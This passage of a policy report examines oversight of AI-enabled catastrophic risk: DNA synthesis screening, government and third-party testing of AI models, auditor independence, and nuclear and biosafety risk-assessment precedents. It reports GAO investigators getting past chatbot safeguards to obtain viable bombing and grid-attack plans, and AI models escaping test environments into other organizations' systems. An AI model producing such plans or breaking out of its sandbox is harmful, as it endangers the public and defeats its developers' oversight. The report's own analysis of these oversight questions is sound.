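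The policy's main gap is that it still covers only people who take federal research money. Esvelt welcomed it as a start but raised this problem and found some of its key wording vague, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that screening systems that compare orders with a list of known dangers will probably miss agents that AI has designed. NIST will test screening systems, but only as far as its funding allows.

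It is hard to credit any one adviser with this result. The 2026 policy starts screening at 50 base pairs, the length Alstott suggested in 2023, but other people worked on the issue during the three years in between. Casagrande's box may have made the danger vivid to officials, but there is no public evidence that anyone wrote a rule because of it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support, and several biosecurity incidents.

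Officials could also adopt screening without deciding which RAND publication was right, which was true of few other proposals about AI. Screening works the same way whether the buyer got instructions from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course. Measures aimed at the models depend much more on which publication is right, and they have made less progress. The model tests in Trump's June 2026 order leave out biology, although Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, had urged Congress six months earlier to support biological evaluations (*Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, 2025).

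Only Congress can extend screening to privately funded customers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, would regulate DNA synthesis more widely. The House bill, introduced on August 31, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one bill for the next Congress.

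## Testing and auditing AI models: who does it and who pays

In 2023 Anthropic chose and paid the firm Gryphon to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a biological weapon. By the end of 2026 there were three main arrangements for testing how dangerous a model is. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with help from contractors. GAO, Congress's auditor, tested four chatbots without telling the companies that make them. Six companies promised the White House that each would hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026.

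| | CAISI | GAO | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester | The government | GAO, which did the work itself | The company |
| Who pays | Mostly the government | Congress | The company |
| Access | Models before release, if the developer agrees | The products any customer can use | Whatever the company and its auditor agree on |
| Who sees the results | Officials and the developer, and sometimes the public | The public, without model names or dangerous details | A committee of the company's board |
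| What follows from a bad result | No fixed consequence | Nothing, unless Congress or the company acts | The company is supposed to fix the problem |

### How far CAISI relies on outsiders

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST says developers work with it voluntarily. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could look for security flaws.

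Most of CAISI's known contracts are for writing the tests. In August 2025 NIST gave Battelle, a large nonprofit research contractor, an award titled *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). In its solicitation, NIST had planned one-year agreements with several suppliers, each with four optional extensions. A second supplier, Signature Science, announced an agreement that October with a $3 million ceiling on orders, according to IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*. Such an agreement sets the terms for later task orders but doesn't oblige the agency to place any, so the ceiling is a poor guide to how much work CAISI bought.

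In September 2025, NIST made a firmer commitment by giving Analygence a one-year order to develop tasks that measure how well leading models can hack. The order was worth up to $2,095,338, and two small businesses bid for it, according to HigherGov. The order and the Signature Science ceiling total about $5.1 million, roughly 1 percent of the maximum value of RAND's five-year contract with Homeland Security.

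CAISI also has an unpaid partner, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and AI developers. In February 2025 CAISI announced a joint research agreement with Scale, a type of agreement under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but no money. The first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about two-thirds right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered a question even when they had identified its potential for harmful use.

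Like Gryphon's questions, DualChem doesn't show how much more a novice would gain from a model than from a search engine. The high rate of answers is also hard to interpret, because most people who ask such questions have legitimate reasons.

Scale's position is a bigger concern. In June 2025 Meta, which develops models that the government might want to test, bought 49 percent of the company. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that a good test must contain questions that are new to the models. Meta's rivals could reasonably ask how Scale keeps such questions from its largest shareholder. Scale's agreement with the government is not a procurement contract, so the conflict-of-interest rules for government contractors do not cover it. Scale also hopes for more work, and Fenkell said it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

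CAISI needs help even to run the models. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a notice in which NIST asked which private firms could host models whose weights are public, a service CAISI needed for its assigned evaluations.

CAISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models, on contractors and Scale for many of its test questions, and on private firms for some of its computing. It decides which dangers to study (the government chose chemistry for DualChem) and what to conclude. This is a reasonable division of labor for a small office, but whoever writes the questions has a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous. The contracts don't show how much of a typical evaluation CAISI's own staff carry out.

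### Results the public does not see

In mid-2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A Reuters review found that the Commerce Department had also removed the details of its May agreements from its website (ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

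Members of Congress from both parties objected or asked questions. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the reported halt in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that the June order assigned measuring models' hacking abilities to a classified process under the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and the reported removal of two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls (Khanna, 2026).

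CAISI still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

NIST still publishes some work on AI. It has posted about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps its users do dangerous things. CAISI and its British counterpart also reported that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The administration wants American companies to dominate AI, so it has little reason to hide bad news about Chinese models, but it is much less certain that it would publish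 equally bad news about an American one.

The White House has also been secretive about its wider testing plans. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that on August 3 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date. The reviews cover only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). CAISI has separately tested some models with public weights.

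There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers. Officials can also act on a result without publishing it. But when results are secret, outsiders can't check whether the tests were sound or whether officials ignored a worrying result. CAISI doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, which protects it from one kind of industry pressure, but it has little protection from White House pressure.

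### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

GAO usually reviews government programs, but in April 2026 its investigators tested commercial chatbots by posing as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the 2023 hearing with Jeff Alstott, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

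GAO investigators tested two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and ran each chatbot once. All four produced a plan with a method and a location in less than 12 hours. The safeguards on all four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

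GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but said the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The first claim is well supported, but the time saved is less certain because the four runs included no comparison group working without AI. RAND's experiment on biological attacks, which had such a group, found no measurable benefit from older models.

One run per chatbot can show that safeguards fail, but not how often. Even if the four products were equally safe, four safeguard failures in four attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent. One run each is also too little to rank the companies, especially when two of the products faced a different scenario from the other two. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in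 test* (2026). The public can't rank them anyway, because GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. They told GAO they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. Representatives of one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user toward something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity audits, replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

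The company's count is some evidence that safeguards make an attacker work harder. Walsh's reply matters more for a determined attacker, who needs only one usable plan. He also said the results showed that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them. That is true of the safeguards, but the chatbots were following a human's instructions, so the results are not evidence of loss of control. Neither attack would have been large enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

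Of the three kinds of tester, GAO had the best claim to independence because it doesn't answer to the companies or the White House. But it had the least access, since an investigator with a customer's account can't see unreleased models or how a company uses its models internally. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked, but it can't order a company to fix anything. What happens next depends largely on Congress, where Hassan will probably lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027.

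### The auditors that six companies promised to hire

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the two-page text. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

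The part about break-ins responds to real events. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. These small failures of control over an AI system happened during the companies' own testing. A GAO investigator with a customer's account or a CAISI contractor writing chemistry questions would not have seen that testing, but an auditor with access to internal records could investigate the incidents.

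The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on December 3 after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then.

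The companies are therefore hiring auditors a month before they have to decide what the auditors will check. An auditor hired early could help write good standards, but would then be judging its own work. No date has been set for finishing an audit.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the report goes to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes them. The four layers don't include reporting the findings to the government or the public, so a CAISI official might know less about a company's failures than its directors do.

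### When the audited company pays

The main problem with this arrangement is that the auditor's income depends on the company it is judging. If a company can choose among several auditors, it can avoid the strict ones, and even an honest auditor has a reason to soften bad news to keep a client. A company can also limit what the auditor looks at, which makes a favorable report more likely even when everything in it is true.

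The energy company Enron is a well-known cautionary case from accounting. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then created a public board to oversee auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest plan for avoiding this in AI. They found that when developers give outside testers private information, the contracts are usually negotiated individually and rarely made public, and that developers can strongly influence what the testers examine, when they do it and what they publish. The paper recommends that auditors disclose all financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people moving between AI companies and audit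 firms have to wait before starting. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors, and policymakers to create a body, modeled on the accounting board, that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to adopt, but a reader who learns that a company paid its auditor still can't tell whether the report is biased. In accounting, American regulators go further and bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. A similar ban in AI would affect many of the best-qualified people, because they used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares.

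Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client would be harder to apply. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm's independence is considered threatened when one major client supplies more than 15 percent of its fees for two years in a row. An AI auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies in the accord would get about 17 percent from each. Specialist auditors would need more clients, or another source of money, to stay under such a limit. Large consultancies could meet it easily, but they often have other business with the same companies.

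A separate funder could weaken the tie between auditors and the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an organization that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. It would help most if companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors. The federation overlooks CAISI when it complains that safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select, but it fairly describes what the accord requires.

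Independent auditors are of little use without access to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the first of which is the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the system changes, since a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

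Even an independent auditor would lack an agreed way to measure the danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts that found many open questions about how to turn test results into estimates of catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety rules, but would find it much harder to judge whether those rules make a catastrophe unlikely.

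### From promises to legal duties

Illinois has gone further than the accord. A law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't drop a legal duty when an audit becomes inconvenient. But a legal requirement alone doesn't make audits independent, and it gives companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

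Some members of both parties support federal rules. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in a letter to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also asked for stricter tests of whether models can escape the restricted environments developers run them in.

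The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. The evaluators could see unreleased models and internal incidents without being paid by the company. CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests they would still need protection from an administration that disliked their findings. The government would also have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the companies' own auditors would probably start work first.

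## The nuclear precedent: reactor accident studies from 1957 to 1979

Until January 1975, the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and decided whether reactors were safe enough to run. The AEC turned to outside scientists to estimate how bad a reactor accident could be, first in 1957, again in 1964, and on a much larger scale in 1972. Congress had abolished the AEC by the time the last study came out in final form, and in 1979 the agency's successor withdrew its support for the study's summary.

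### A worst case without a probability

In 1957 Congress was working on the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident and promised government money to help cover the damage. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for both houses, wanted to know how large that damage could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research center on Long Island, produced the AEC's study of the question, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740.

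Brookhaven's scientists imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, 30 miles upwind of a major city. The antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007) notes that this meant at most 200 megawatts of electricity, a fifth of what a typical plant produced by the 1970s. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the government's own nuclear historian, Wellock (2021), reports that an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if the reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives an estimate of up to 43,000 injuries.

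A worst case suited the purpose, because legislators deciding how much money to promise needed to know the largest possible bill, but it did not show how often such an accident would happen. No commercial reactor was running in the United States yet, so there was no record to work from. The AEC polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give a number, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an official history by Bartel (2016).

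The AEC's safety committee had already used the figure of one in a million in 1950, when it said that odds that low would settle its worries about the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Seven years later, experts with almost no data arrived at the same figure, which makes it look more like a convention than an estimate.

### The unpublished update

The Joint Committee asked for a new version in 1964. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give worse results, but a committee member expected the newer safety systems to improve them. The update's results were worse, with a worst case of 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

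The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these figures in context, and hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to calculate one. Wellock describes two attempts. The first used the short operating record, and showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. With 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow two major accidents a year. The second mixed judgment with data on failed parts, and gave a probability between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per year. At the lowest probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe, on average, before a major accident. The limit from the first attempt is 20 trillion times the lowest probability from the second.

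The AEC's regulatory staff called the estimates useless, and the agency published nothing. It told the Joint Committee only that the consequences of an accident had grown because the plants were larger. Distrusting the probabilities was reasonable, but it did not justify withholding the damage estimates, which were made with the same methods as those the AEC had published in 1957.

Antinuclear activists asked the AEC for the update, and it refused. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked in 1970, the AEC refused again but promised him a new study. It released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

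### What the AEC wanted from Rasmussen

By 1972 the AEC had little credibility. A federal court had rebuked it for neglecting environmental law, and opponents at a public hearing accused it of silencing a staff witness who doubted its position on emergency cooling. The AEC therefore looked for an outsider to run the new study and chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT.

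The final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), describes the team as independent. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, who funded the study and set its general terms but gave no other direction. But he worked part time, and an AEC official, Saul Levine, ran the project from day to day. About ten of the 60 people involved were AEC employees, and much of the work took place at AEC headquarters. The study took three years and cost about $4 million.

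The commissioners were also less detached than the report suggests. Wellock used a notebook in which Tom Murley, an AEC staff member, recorded their discussions. The general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, resisted any estimate of casualties until he had seen reassuring probabilities, and involved himself in staff assignments. He also had the team add a section, which became the executive summary, comparing reactors with cars, airplanes and other everyday dangers.

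In May 1973, before doing much of the analysis, Rasmussen told the commissioners he put the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects at roughly one in a million. They approved the full study. That September he told Congress he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

The sponsor wanted good news and had hired a director who expected to deliver it. But the team calculated that the chance of a core melting was about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, 50 times the traditional estimate of one in a million. Publishing that number is better evidence of the team's honesty than anything in its terms of reference. The team was much less independent in how it presented its results.

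### Event trees and fault trees

No large commercial reactor had melted down, so the team could not use past meltdowns to estimate how often they would happen. Instead, it broke each possible accident into smaller failures, estimated how often those happened, and combined those estimates using two kinds of diagram.

A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to its causes. In one of the team's examples, a reactor's emergency equipment needs alternating current to run the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Losing either one stops the equipment, so the probabilities add. If each fails one time in 1,000 when needed, emergency power fails two times in 1,000.

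The plant can get alternating current from the public grid or from its own diesel generators, and loses it only if both fail, so the probabilities multiply. If the grid fails with a probability of 0.02 and the diesels with 0.05, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the figure for alternating current above.

An event tree runs forward from an initial accident. The team estimated that a large pipe would break about once in 10,000 reactor-years. After a break, the core is safe if the emergency cooling works, and the cooling needs power. Suppose the cooling fails one time in 100 even when it has power:

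| After the pipe breaks | Result | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | No melt | About 10^-4 |
| Power works, cooling fails | Melt | 10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6 |
| Power fails, so cooling cannot work | Melt | 10^-4 × 0.002 = 2 × 10^-7 |

Adding the last two rows gives 1.2 × 10^-6, or about one melt in 800,000 reactor-years from this kind of accident. The real trees were much larger. A typical fault tree had about 300 basic causes, which could combine in about 30,000 ways to disable a single system.

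The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one storm could bring down the grid and flood the diesels, so that the diesels always failed when the grid did. The chance of losing alternating current would then be 0.02 instead of 0.001, and the last row of the table would be about ten times as large. When one event disables several systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it set off disabled the backup.

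Rasmussen's team searched hard for such links, including shared parts, careless maintenance and operators who might make the same mistake twice. The team still called them "the most uncertain area in the study". The failure rates for single parts were uncertain too, usually by a factor of 10 or 100. Most of these rates came from ordinary power stations and chemical plants, where pumps and valves fail often enough for the failures to be counted, whereas AI has no comparable accident data.

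### The chance of at least one meltdown

The team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which had the two main types of American reactor. It averaged the results to get a core-melt frequency of 5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 × 10^-4. The chance of at least one core melt rises with the number of reactors and the years they operate.

If the frequency p does not change, the chance of at least one melt in N reactor-years is 1 − (1 − p)^N, by the same reasoning as for the six dangers in RAND's assessment. The team was willing to apply its results to 100 reactors for about five years, or 500 reactor-years:

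| Reactor-years | At 5 × 10^-5 | At the upper bound, 3 × 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (100 reactors for one year) | 0.5% | 3% |
| 500 (100 reactors for five years) | 2.5% | 14% |
| 4,000 (100 reactors for 40 years) | 18% | 70% |

The last row goes beyond what the team thought justified, because the team expected reactors to become safer. The table still shows how much the choice of estimate matters, since a meltdown over 40 years is fairly unlikely on the central estimate but more likely than not on the upper bound.

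The team estimated that in most meltdowns the containment would hold back enough radioactivity to keep the expected number of deaths below one. A meltdown would kill 1,000 people quickly only if a large release coincided with bad weather and a crowded area downwind. The team put the chance of this at one in 100 million per reactor-year, which implies about one in 5,000 meltdowns.

### The summary and its critics

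Few people read the appendices, and the twelve-page executive summary was far more reassuring than the analysis justified. According to its charts, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. A table gave an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for car accidents. It was comparing recorded car deaths with a reactor figure that came from a long chain of estimates.

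The charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident, as a footnote acknowledged. The summary's table of cancers stopped at an accident with odds of one in a million, which would cause 170 deaths a year. The main report also included the worst case, which would cause 1,500 a year. The team expected most of these cancers to occur over a few decades, and 30 years at that rate would mean 45,000 deaths. The summary put early deaths from the same accident at 3,300.

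A study group of the American Physical Society, led by Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already concluded in 1975 that the draft of August 1974 badly underestimated deaths from cancer, mainly because it allowed too little for years of exposure to contaminated ground. The final version gave higher estimates of cancer deaths.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) argued that the final report's method could not produce trustworthy absolute probabilities. The group was not neutral, having opposed the AEC in the hearings on emergency cooling, but there was a good precedent for its doubts. Bartel recounts that NASA had used fault trees in the 1960s and had begun to move away from them because the numbers were so uncertain.

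### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, held hearings on the study in March 1977. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, that many people thought the study misled readers about how certain and complete it was. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC's chairman instead offered a technical review of the whole study, which was more useful.

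The NRC chose Harold Lewis to lead the panel. Its six other members included the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, an Environmental Protection Agency official, and a researcher from the electric utilities' institute. The panel had its own conflict of interest. In August 1978, a month before it reported, one member, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office under Levine, the office's director, who had run the Rasmussen study. There is no obvious sign that this softened the panel's conclusions.

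The panel called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and said it had lent itself to misuse. It found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. It blamed thin data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and some questionable statistics.

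The panel nonetheless considered event trees and fault trees the best tools available where there was enough data, and it judged WASH-1400 a substantial advance on earlier attempts to estimate reactor risk. It also wanted regulators to pay more attention to small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, which WASH-1400 had identified as large sources of risk.

The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. Its policy statement on the Lewis review (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, and it agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. But it kept the method and supported wider use of it, which the New York Times headline, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", did not reflect.

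In late 1978, NRC staff also reviewed how the agency had used WASH-1400 in licensing decisions. Many decisions mentioned the study, but it had played a substantive part in only a few. Three needed another look: a review of a planned breeder reactor, a safety target for reactors that fail to shut down, and a judgment about backup power supplies. The staff also admitted that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not explained how uncertain the results were. One employee argued that reliance on the study had led to bad decisions. The survey is imperfect evidence, since people rarely know everything that influenced them, but GAO found no such record at Homeland Security decades later.

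The survey suggests that the study's early use was mostly symbolic. When the final version came out in October 1975, the NRC called it "a soundly based and impressive work" and said that reactors were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Officials quoted that figure far more often than they used the analysis to change a rule.

### What Three Mile Island vindicated

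On March 28, 1979, two months after the policy statement, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, then stuck open. A misleading control panel made the operators think the valve had closed. Cooling water kept escaping, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received no significant dose of radiation.

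The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident WASH-1400 had singled out. For reactors of the Surry type, the team had found that breaks between half an inch and two inches across would cause about seven times as many meltdowns as the largest breaks, on which regulators had concentrated. The team was also right that a core could melt without a disaster outside the plant.

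The Reactor Safety Study had not predicted the accident at Three Mile Island. As Bartel points out, its analysis of the Surry plant contained no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they had misread an instrument. Three Mile Island's reactor also came from another manufacturer and had different steam generators, so the sequences are not directly comparable. A single accident in which the containment held cannot confirm the study's very low odds of an accident in which the containment fails.

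The accident also didn't support the study's central estimate of how often cores melt. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study came out, and about 50 plants were operating, so the total by March 1979 was probably a little under 500. The chance of a melt by then was about 2.5 percent on the central estimate and 14 percent at the upper bound. The team counted any partial melt as a full one. A single accident can't settle how often cores melt, but this one was more than five times as likely at the upper bound, which fits the Lewis panel's complaint about uncertainty.

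The industry disagreed. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal Nuclear Technology, reported that the utilities' research institute had found the error bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. The paper compared the study's predictions with the operating record of American, foreign and US Navy reactors. The Navy reactors added many more years of experience, but they were smaller, had a different design and were run by differently trained crews.

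The study's most useful finding was published more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, but the public argument was mostly about the study's summary. According to Wellock, the NRC applied the study's insights in its rules after the accident. It did not issue a rule on another danger the team had identified, the loss of all alternating-current power, until 1988.

### How the correction happened

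Outsiders could not correct the 1965 update because they could not read it. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, published its methods and data in long technical appendices, partly so that readers could review them critically. It circulated a draft, received about 90 letters of comment and printed its replies in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The Lewis panel complained that the study was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. But the panel could compare the criticisms with the replies, and it found that some of the replies were evasive.

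The panel spent about a year on the review and heard from people on all sides. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists had made some of the same points earlier, but the NRC could more easily dismiss a known opponent than a panel it had appointed and paid.

By then the agency that regulated nuclear power was also separate from the one that promoted it. The AEC had wanted the study to replace an embarrassing earlier one, and would have found it very hard to disown the result. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so it could admit the error more easily. But separation alone was not enough to make it do so. The NRC was nine months old when it praised the final report, Levine stayed on as a senior official, and the commissioners ordered a review only after Udall pressed them.

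The NRC later studied the gaps the panel had found, including earthquakes, fires and human error, and did most of this work after Three Mile Island. In 1990 it published a new assessment of five plants. The results were similar to those of 1975 but somewhat better, according to Bartel. The NRC reported that experience had revealed kinds of failure less well recognized at the time of the Rasmussen study, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps. It advised caution with any estimate that put core damage below once in 100,000 reactor-years.

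## The biosecurity precedent: risk assessments of laboratories and virus research

Laboratories that study deadly pathogens raise much the same problem as reactors. A serious accident is unlikely but could do enormous damage, and the agency that estimates the risk often wants the work to go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, faced this problem with a laboratory in Boston and later with experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security faced it with an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. In all three cases, outside scientists could read the assessment and criticize it publicly.

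### Boston's South End

In the 2000s NIH was funding a biosafety level 4 laboratory at Boston University. Level 4 is the highest level of containment, for pathogens such as Ebola virus. The site was in the South End, a crowded part of the city. NIH assessed the risk itself and concluded that the South End was at least as safe as less populated alternatives.

The Massachusetts environment office asked the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academies, to check this conclusion. In November 2007 the Council's committee called the analysis "not sound and credible". According to Boston University, the committee found that NIH had not adequately identified the worst cases and had given too little information to compare the sites. Massachusetts had also asked NIH to consider a deliberate release. When the committee asked why it had not done so, NIH cited the federal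 environmental law under which it had prepared the draft.

The same day, Boston University Medical Center (2007) said it was confident that NIH would address the concerns. It also offered to help document that the South End was "as safe as or safer than" the alternatives, so it had settled on a conclusion before anyone had redone the analysis. NIH also had a stake in that conclusion because it was paying for the building, as CIDRAP's *Panel faults NIH risk assessment for Boston biodefense lab* (2007) noted.

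NIH then supervised a new assessment by the consultancy Tetra Tech, which the National Research Council reviewed while it was under way. In 2010 the council's committee objected that Tetra Tech had used expert opinion to fill gaps in the data on 13 pathogens, according to Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks*. The draft that NIH took to a public hearing in April 2012 was 1,756 pages long, according to Lisker (2012), a member of the public who sent in comments.

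The university finished the building in 2008 but did not begin level 4 research there until 2018. Lawsuits and local permits caused much of the delay. The Council's review helped postpone the work and made NIH produce a much fuller analysis, but the laboratory stayed where NIH and the university wanted it. NIH's first assessment looks like symbolic use, because it defended a site NIH was already funding.

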